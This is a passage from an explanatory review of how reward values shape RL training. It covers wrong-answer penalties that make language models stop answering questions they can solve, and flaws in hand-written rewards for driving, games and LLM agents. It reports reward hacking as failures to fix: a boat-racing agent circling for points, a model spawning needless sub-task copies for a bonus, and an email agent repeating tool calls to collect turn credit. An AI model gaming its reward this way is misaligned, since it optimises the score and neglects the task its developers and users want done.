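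The trained model also kept its ability in mathematics. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, and its share of wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%.

### Predicting where a model stops answering

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, used the threshold to predict the penalty at which a model would switch from answering to abstaining. Their model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, solved 70.1% of the GSM8K training problems it answered. Setting λ/(1 + λ) equal to 0.701 gives λ = 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps at penalties above and below this value, then tested it on 500 new problems.

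| Penalty | Multiple of 2.34 | Threshold | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 75% | about 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

The model abstained on 2% of the problems before training. The prediction was correct for penalties well below and well above the switching point, but the model trained at 1.25 times the predicted penalty kept answering, contrary to the prediction.

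The model kept answering because it became better at mathematics during training. At the start, its success rate of 70% was below the 75% it needed, so abstaining earned more on average. Within 40 steps, its success rate on the training problems it answered had passed 75%. Most of this rise probably came from improvement rather than from skipping hard problems, because the success rate also rose in the runs with the lowest penalty, where the model hardly ever abstained. At four times the predicted penalty, the success rate reached only 77% to 80%, short of the 90% needed, before the model stopped answering.

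Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between improving and giving up. They tested the idea in a logic task where the safe option was an unproved claim that always earned a fixed reward. Four models earned a reward for a harder, checkable answer only when it was valid. Four others earned that reward at random, as often as the starting model's answers had been valid. In both groups, the expected reward for the harder answer started 5% below what the model needed to prefer it. All four models with the real check gave fewer checkable answers at first and then recovered, because better answers earned more. All four with random rewards ended up almost always choosing the safe option.

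The result at four times the predicted penalty also departs from Chow's rule. The rule applies to each question separately, so a model that always solves a problem should answer it at any penalty, yet both models abstained on every problem that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts. At penalties below 2.34, the models still answered most problems on which their chance of success was below the threshold. The average success rate predicted the models' behaviour much better than the success rate on each problem did. At 1.25 times the predicted penalty, the model did sort problems by difficulty to some extent, abstaining on 11% of those it had solved at most five times out of eight and 1% of the rest. These results come from six runs of one small model.

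### An abrupt drop in answering

A model's coverage is the share of questions it answers. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers can control coverage by changing the abstention reward. They kept the rewards at +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, and trained a separate 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for each abstention reward on each of three sets of factual questions.

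With an abstention reward of −1, the models answered almost everything. Raising it to −0.9 cut coverage abruptly, although abstaining is then optimal only when the chance of success is below 5%. Further increases to −0.75, −0.5 and 0 had little effect, and coverage didn't always fall.

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained three models with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5. The threshold rises from 25% to 75% over this range, but coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. The table shows some of the results, including the exception, Llama on PopQA.

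| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Qwen2.5, Natural Questions | Qwen2.5, TriviaQA | Llama, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 51.7% | 73.9% | 38.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50.6% | 72.7% | 43.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 47.0% | 72.7% | 45.5% |

Llama answered more PopQA questions as the reward for abstaining increased, the opposite of what the rule predicts. Wei and colleagues had found a clearer effect on CRAG, where the same three rewards raised abstention from 15% to 34%. The abstention reward can therefore affect coverage, but the rule alone doesn't predict by how much.

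### What group normalisation removes

Group normalisation can explain much of the abrupt drop. Suppose that k of the G attempts at a question earn the higher of two reward levels, r1, and the others earn r2. The group's mean is r2 + (k/G)(r1 − r2), and its standard deviation is (r1 − r2)·√(k(G − k))/G. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the gap r1 − r2, which leaves

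advantage at the higher level = √((G − k)/k)
advantage at the lower level = −√(k/(G − k))

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58, whether the reward levels are 1 and 0, 10 and 9, or 1,000 and 0. With only two levels, training still favours the higher one. But if the reward has three levels, the advantages in a group that contains only two of them don't depend on the middle ratio.

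Suppose the model attempts a question five times, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, and gives four wrong answers, each earning −1, and one abstention. If abstaining also earns −1, all five rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. If it earns any more than that, even −0.9, the abstention gets an advantage of 2, the same as if it earned 0 or +0.5.

We can calculate how this moves the threshold, assuming that each answer to a question has the same independent chance of being right. The third column below gives the chance of success at which one abstention among four answers has an average advantage of zero, and the last column gives the chance at which one answer among four abstentions does.

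| Reward for abstaining | Chow's rule | One abstention, four answers | One answer, four abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.9 | 5% | about 30% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 25% | about 38% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| +0.5 | 75% | about 62% | 50% |

The threshold jumps between −1 and −0.9 and then changes much less than it should, which resembles what Zhang and colleagues observed. The calculation doesn't explain why Llama's coverage of PopQA rose.

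Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove the result in the last column for groups of any size. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If one attempt answers and the other G − 1 abstain, the formulas above give the answer an advantage of +√(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever λ is. If the answer is right with probability q, its average advantage is

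q·√(G − 1) − (1 − q)·√(G − 1) = (2q − 1)·√(G − 1)

This is positive when q is above one half, so the effective penalty is 1 even if the developer chose 9. Suppose the penalty is 9 and the model answers in only one of eight attempts, with a 70% chance of being right. That answer has an average advantage of about 1.06, so training makes answering more likely. Without the division by the standard deviation, its average advantage would be −1.75, and training would make answering less likely, as it should with a penalty of 9.

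This distortion is strongest when the model rarely answers. Che and colleagues show that in large groups with several answers, training pushes the model toward or away from answering as the chosen penalty intends, even if most attempts still abstain. For questions with a chance of success between 50% and the intended threshold, training therefore encourages answers when they are rare and discourages them when they are more common. The model settles at answering about one attempt in G, the group size, so the group size determines how often it abstains on these questions. At a penalty of 4.5, this affects every question with a chance of success between 50% and 82%.

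Developers can avoid the problem by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as Bottman and Oblomkov did. Some training systems instead discard groups in which every attempt earns the same reward, then sample replacements. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't help, because the discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the reward update.

### Adding several binary rewards

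Developers also create extra reward levels by adding binary rewards, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 1 for the required format. Suppose a group has two attempts and one earns nothing. The totals are 0 and 1 if the other attempt earns one reward, and 0 and 2 if it earns both. Group normalisation turns both pairs into −1 and +1, so meeting both requirements counts no more than meeting one.

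*GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each reward separately within the group before adding them. In the example, the better attempt gets an advantage of +1 if it meets one requirement and +2 if it meets both. Then normalising across the batch of prompts stops the advantages from growing as developers add more rewards. The method produced more distinct advantages than GRPO, and its training did not collapse on a mathematics task where GRPO's did.

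However, separate normalisation can erase the size of a wrong-answer penalty. The rewards +1, 0 and −λ are the sum of two rewards, one that gives 1 for a correct answer and one that gives −λ for a wrong answer. Each has two levels, so normalising them separately cancels λ in every group. To preserve the penalty's relative size, the developer would have to weight the two rewards after normalising them.

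### How a penalty can silence a model

Che and colleagues also describe a failure that doesn't depend on group normalisation. Suppose the model answers a question with probability σ, which depends on an adjustable number v through σ = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). Let q be the chance that its answer is right, so that answering has an expected reward of q − (1 − q)λ. Increasing v by a small amount changes the expected reward at the rate

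σ(1 − σ)·(q − (1 − q)λ)

The factor σ(1 − σ) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. A model that almost never answers therefore learns very slowly that it should answer.

One might expect a KL penalty to restore a model that has stopped answering, but the penalty's effect on v is

−β·σ(1 − σ)·(v − v₀)

where v₀ is the starting value and β the penalty's coefficient. This contains the same factor, so the pull back towards the starting model disappears along with the reward signal.

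Slow learning alone wouldn't make a model abstain on questions it can answer. If every question had its own v, each would settle at v₀ plus the expected reward for answering divided by β, which is the KL optimum from earlier. For small β, this agrees with Chow's rule. Che and colleagues find that collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses reward on average, because the average success rate is below λ/(1 + λ).
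- The decisions on different questions depend on shared parameters, through a signal with a limited range.
- Abstaining is one of the actions the model can choose during training.

One of their simulations has equal numbers of easy questions, which the model gets right 90% of the time, and hard ones, which it gets right 20% of the time. At a penalty of 4.5, answering an easy question has an expected reward of 0.45 and answering a hard one −3.4. The hard questions push the shared parameters towards abstaining much more strongly than the easy ones push them towards answering, so the model stops answering either kind. The factor σ(1 − σ) is then tiny for the easy questions too, so recovery takes very long. With the most informative signal they tried, the best policy answered 46.9% of the questions, but the trained policy answered none.

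The average reward during training rises from below zero towards zero as the model stops answering, so it is easy to mistake this failure for progress.

Che and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 models on factual questions chosen so that answering everything would lose reward. The models had to begin each response with a token for either answering or refusing. They subtracted a baseline from the rewards without dividing by the standard deviation, which ruled out group normalisation as a cause.

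The researchers measured the effect on 500 questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered well. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control experiment, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that the reward signal from the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones.

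A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. The model stopped answering for about 6,000 steps and then recovered, reaching a median answering probability of 1.0 and a mean of 0.65. The smaller model had not recovered after 8,000 steps.

The same explanation fits Bottman and Oblomkov's results. At four times their predicted penalty, answering lost reward on average throughout training, and the models abstained even on problems they could always solve. At 1.25 times, answering also lost reward at first, but the model improved quickly enough to end that loss before it stopped answering.

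Wei and colleagues' success with a penalty of 1 is harder to explain. Che and colleagues point out that group normalisation can't distort this penalty, because the effective penalty is also 1. They also suggest that answering may not have lost reward on average, since the training questions were curated or came with helpful documents. But when Wei and colleagues tested their models without documents, the Llama model trained to answer everything was right on only 42.8% of CRAG questions, so answering all of them would have lost reward. The version that earned 0 for abstaining still answered 55% of them. Its training questions may have been easier than the test questions, or written refusals, which Che and colleagues did not test, may behave differently from a forced choice between two tokens.

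### Training confidence instead of abstention

Che and colleagues' remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. The developer then chooses a threshold after training and withholds answers whose confidence is below it. The training reward is

α·Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the weight of correctness. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how well stated probabilities match results. If the answer is right with probability q, the expected reward changes with c at the rate 2(q − c), so the best report is c = q. No factor in this rate vanishes merely because the model has become cautious.

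The weight on correctness, α, must be large enough. With α = 0, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports this honestly earns 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.79 on average. It could earn 1 by always giving wrong answers and reporting a confidence of 0. With α = 2, the first strategy earns 1.39 and the second still earns 1, so the model does better by keeping its accuracy. Che and colleagues prove that when α is above 1, an increase in accuracy is always rewarded.

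Using α = 2 on the same mixture of questions raised the smaller model's coverage from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. Its confidence also became more accurate. The larger model reached a coverage of 98% and an accuracy of 94%. A simple classifier estimated the models' confidence from their internal activity, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when models state their confidence in words.

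In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already trained models to state a numerical confidence, using a reward that combines correctness with a Brier score. This improved both the models' accuracy and how well their confidence matched their results.

Zhang and colleagues train the model only for accuracy, with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, and use a separate method to estimate confidence and decide which answers to withhold. When both methods answered the same share of questions, the error rate among answered questions was on average 1.5 percentage points lower with Zhang and colleagues' method than with Wei and colleagues'. Zhang and colleagues' method did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The average advantage came from Qwen3-8B, a model trained to reason at length. On the other two models, their method did slightly worse on average.

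Zhang and colleagues also examined why training with an abstention reward reduces errors. They compared the trained model with the untrained model plus a simple filter that withholds answers when repeated attempts disagree in meaning. In both cases, the untrained model would have got about 84% of the withheld questions wrong. The trained model was no better than the filter at choosing when to abstain, and it made fewer errors because its answers had improved.

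Separating the tasks lets developers change the wrong-answer penalty without retraining, by moving the confidence threshold to the new value of λ/(1 + λ). This works as intended only if the confidence estimates match the actual chance of being right. Accuracy training sometimes made the model's own confidence signals less reliable, especially in Llama, but a classifier that Zhang and colleagues fitted to the model's internal activity after training was much less affected.

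## Setting penalties and bonuses in practice

Most designers choose reward values by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% said they had refined their most recent reward function this way. Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, choose rewards for a small task whose optimal policy the researchers could compute.

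### Choosing four reward levels by feel

In the task, an agent spends 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty. After the agent drinks, thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each step and lasts until it drinks again. The goal is to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible.

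The experts chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise expresses the goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97% of the experts added rewards to guide the agent, such as one for not being thirsty.

| Reward function | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry only | Thirsty only | Neither | Optimal policy |
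|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact goal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Correct in every layout |
| Expert 23 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Correct with food and water at adjacent corners, wrong at opposite ones |
| Expert 25 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 | Drink forever |

Of the experts, 53% submitted rewards that failed to express the task in at least one layout. Slow learning can't explain these failures, because Booth and colleagues computed a near-optimal policy for each reward function directly. With food and water at adjacent corners, 83% of the reward functions worked, compared with 47% at opposite corners.

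Expert 25 ranked the four states from best to worst and gave each a number that matched its rank. This method ignores how long the agent spends in each state. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on this expert's grid. Standing at the water earns 0.3 per step. A meal lasts about ten steps before thirst returns and earns at most 0.7 more per step, or 7 in total. The agent then has to walk back hungry and thirsty, earning 1.3 less per step than it would by drinking, or 11.7 less in total. So the agent should never leave the water. Most experts (83%) judged states one at a time like this, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up.

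Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 experts (68%) overfitted their rewards to one learning setup. They counted a case as overfitting if an earlier reward function from the same expert clearly beat the final one under at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition is generous, since "clearly" meant only four extra steps without hunger per 200-step episode. But some of the differences were very large. With one algorithm, an expert's early rewards of −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1 gave 138,092 steps without hunger over all of training, while the final rewards of −5, 15, 5 and 100 gave 1,031. The relative gaps in the two sets are similar, but the second set is about 95 times as large. The size of the rewards probably caused most of the drop, since neural networks are sensitive to it.

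In a larger experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well Q-learning did with each, then changed one setting and ranked them again. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between the rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is optimal. Changing the learning rate can't, yet the correlation was still only 0.11. How well a reward function works in one setup may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it works in another, at least in this small task.

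### The crash rate that a reward implies

With three outcomes, a designer can check the gaps between their rewards before training by working out which gambles an optimal agent would accept. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) does this for published reward functions for self-driving cars. It compares a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked.

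Seven of the nine reward functions that could be evaluated gave a higher return for crashing than for staying parked. One gave 1 for every metre of progress and subtracted at most 0.00002 for collision damage. On a 1 km trip, a car that crashed halfway would get a return of about 501, compared with 0 for a parked car.

If the parked car ranks between the other two outcomes, the middle ratio gives the share of trips that must succeed for driving to be better than parking. Suppose a 10 km trip earns 1 per kilometre, parking earns 0 and a crash costs 100. A successful trip then earns 10, and a crash halfway earns 5 − 100 = −95. The middle ratio is

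m = (0 + 95)/(10 + 95) ≈ 0.905

At this success rate, the car completes 9.5 trips for every crash. It covers 95 km on those trips and 5 km on the one that ends in a crash, so one crash per 100 km is acceptable under this reward.

When parking gives no reward and there is no discounting, driving breaks even if the reward for progress between two crashes equals the penalty for one crash. The break-even distance between crashes is therefore the crash penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. A designer who wants at least 100,000 km between crashes needs a penalty 100,000 times the reward per kilometre, whatever the length of the trip.

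The two reward functions that ranked parking above crashing still favoured driving over parking at very high crash rates. One, for crossing an intersection, gave 1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a crash and −0.01 per step. Knox and colleagues estimate that a successful crossing takes 20 steps and earns 0.8, a crash halfway earns −10.1, and waiting until time runs out earns −1. The middle ratio is therefore 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. If the crossing is 20 metres long, driving is better than waiting as long as crashes happen less often than once per 0.11 km. Under the strictest of the nine reward functions, the limit was one crash per 1.02 km, about 2,000 times the rate Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. They had to guess some speeds and distances, but no plausible guess would close a gap that large.

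These figures show how many crashes a designer has agreed to accept in exchange for progress. They don't predict how often a trained car would crash, because every crash still lowers the return, and an agent that can avoid crashes without giving up much progress will do so. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing video game, where a crash harms nobody.

A realistic crash penalty may teach an inexperienced agent never to drive, much as penalties for wrong answers can make a language model stop answering. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The final reward then reflects the intended trade-off, but the designer has to plan the increases.

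### When partial credit outranks the goal

A small reward can also outweigh a large one if the agent can collect it repeatedly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

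We can calculate how large a finishing bonus would have had to be to prevent this. Suppose one circuit takes k steps and earns q at the end, while reaching the finish takes T steps and earns F. If we ignore any targets on the way to the finish, circling forever is better when

q·γᵏ⁻¹/(1 − γᵏ) > F·γᵀ⁻¹

With q = 3, k = 10 and T = 100, the finishing bonus has to exceed about 78 at γ = 0.99 and about 330 at γ = 0.999. The required bonus grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so for any fixed bonus, an agent with γ close enough to 1 never finishes. With a time limit and no discounting, the agent would circle until it had just enough time left to finish.

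Developers of language-model agents have run into the same problem. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a model that can hand sub-tasks to copies of itself. The model earned up to 1 for solving its own task, plus a bonus for successful delegation. In one version, the bonus was 0.4 for each sub-task that a copy completed, so three easy sub-tasks earned 1.2, more than the task itself. The model launched more and more copies on needless sub-tasks, and its success rate fell sharply after 40 training steps. Multiplying 0.4 by the share of sub-tasks that succeeded instead capped the bonus at 0.4, and training remained stable.

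ZenML, which keeps a database of language-model applications, describes a simpler case. An email agent received partial credit for taking more turns and learned to repeat its last tool call until it reached the turn limit.

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, found a less clear-cut version of this problem in a model that edits film trailers. A second model scored each turn, and these scores counted half as much as the quality of the result. Late in training, the turn scores kept rising while the results got worse. In tests after training, the editing model used up its budget before finishing in 44.1% of runs and had an overall score of 0.334, compared with 0.3% and 0.413 for a model trained on results alone. The simple arithmetic of the boat race doesn't apply here, because the training normalised the scores at each turn. Zhao and colleagues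 suggest that the model overused behaviour that had helped at first, such as inspecting frames.

The turn scores still improved results on the longest type of task, even at a fixed weight. When Zhao and colleagues reduced that weight to zero partway through training, the overall score rose to 0.447.

Capping partial credit is another way to keep failed runs from scoring as high as successful ones. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives its agents 0.1 per tool call, up to a total of 1, plus 1 for success or −1 for failure. Apart from a small formatting bonus, the best failed run earns 0 and the worst successful run earns 1. *ProCredit* (2026) instead rewards the change in the share of a task's checks that pass. An agent that undoes a step loses the reward it gained, so a loop earns nothing if there is no discounting, as with potential-based shaping.

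Replacing totals with averages or shares can create new loopholes. When *ScalePRM* (2025) rewarded models for their average score per reasoning step, the models split simple operations into many easy steps. When it instead divided the reward by the number of steps, they put the whole solution into one step.

Calculating the rewards also can't rule out every loop. In a grid task in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), up to 18 of 20 agents learned to pick up and drop an object repeatedly, although this was not the optimal policy. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) measures how often runs that score above 80% for progress still fail, which is a useful test during training when rewards include partial credit.

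### Alternatives to tuning the numbers

Checking the implied trade-offs takes little more than arithmetic and would have caught most of the failures above. But it covers only the outcomes the designer thinks to compare. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the example of a robot that encounters lava, which its designer had never considered. The designer also has to decide what trade-off is acceptable, such as how many kilometres per crash.

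Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, which lets designers use existing estimates. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million. If a kilometre of travel is worth $1, travel breaks even at one death per 11.6 million km. Other outcomes, such as a frightened passenger, are harder to price.

**Limits instead of penalties.** A designer can limit how often a bad event happens and maximise something else within that limit. Suppose the warehouse robot with four speed settings may break at most 15% of its parcels, which is a discounted weight of 1.5. The policy with the most on-time deliveries then uses the brisk setting on three quarters of its steps and the slow one on the rest. No middle ratio can make such a mixture the only optimal policy, so a designer can specify it with a limit but not with three reward levels.

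A common way to enforce a limit is to let the algorithm adjust a penalty, raising it when the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. If an on-time parcel earns 1 and a late one 0, the penalty for a broken parcel settles around 1.5. At that penalty the brisk and slow settings have equal expected reward, so the robot may alternate between breaking 20% of its parcels and breaking none. The designer must also choose a limit that some policy can meet, and a limit on the average still allows bad individual runs. The limit must apply to the right quantity too. In the earlier example where no penalty was large enough, limiting the expected number of steps in bad states would favour the same wrong action.

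Designers can also rank objectives in a strict order. In a lexicographic ranking, like the one Kazemi and colleagues use, a less important objective matters only when policies tie on the more important ones. The designer doesn't have to set a penalty, but the agent can't give up any of a more important objective to do better on a less important one. A robot that puts unbroken parcels first always uses the slow setting and delivers every parcel late, and a car that puts avoiding crashes first stays parked. Designers can allow some slack in the first objective, but then they have to choose a limit on that slack.

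Multi-objective methods keep the reward signals separate, learn policies for many possible weightings, and leave the choice until later. Knox and colleagues note that this suits driving, where fuel prices change often. It also lets people choose between results, such as a robot that breaks 20% of its parcels and one that breaks none, which may be easier than choosing a middle ratio of penalty to bonus. These methods require extra training and produce a larger set of policies to test. Somebody still has to choose, and Knox and colleagues recommend applying their checks to that choice too.

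**Human comparisons.** Designers can also learn reward values from people's comparisons of behaviour. This avoids asking people for numbers, which the experts in Booth and colleagues' study handled badly. But people may also ignore how rewards accumulate when they compare behaviours. Booth and colleagues cite earlier evidence that non-experts do this when they train an agent with feedback. Knox and colleagues add that there is no obvious way to test a learned reward function without already knowing the right one, though the crash-rate calculation can expose some errors.

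*Inverse Reward Design* treats the numbers in a designer's hand-written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. Booth and colleagues' results support this approach, since many experts wrote rewards that were right in the layouts they had in mind but wrong in others.

### One reward or several

The argument for a single reward is that an agent's choices imply trade-offs whether or not anyone writes them down, and writing them down as numbers at least lets other people check them. A manager who approves the brisk setting over the other three has in effect placed the middle ratio between 0.4 and 0.6. More generally, Bowling and colleagues' theorem shows that one reward function can represent any preferences that satisfy the theorem's axioms.

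One reply is that the axioms may not hold. For example, a designer might refuse to accept any chance of a fatal crash for a faster trip, which violates continuity. This is less convincing for driving, since people accept a small risk of death whenever they get into a car. A stronger reply is that passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators want different things, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to combine their preferences. Even if a suitable reward function exists, people may not be able to write it, as the task with food and water shows.

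The argument against a single reward is that the total doesn't show what produced it. For example, the warehouse robot's fast and brisk settings can earn almost the same total even though the fast one breaks far more parcels. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) also warns that every extra shaping term gives the agent something new to exploit.

Designers can address much of this by recording each outcome separately while still training on the total. Booth and colleagues recommend writing the reward function twice, once to state the task and once, with whatever changes help, to train the agent. Designers can then test the second version against the first. This makes the hidden changes visible, but it doesn't make the agent adjustable. If the cost of a broken parcel doubles, an agent trained on a single total may need retraining, while a designer who kept the signals separate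 during training can switch to another policy the agent has already learned.
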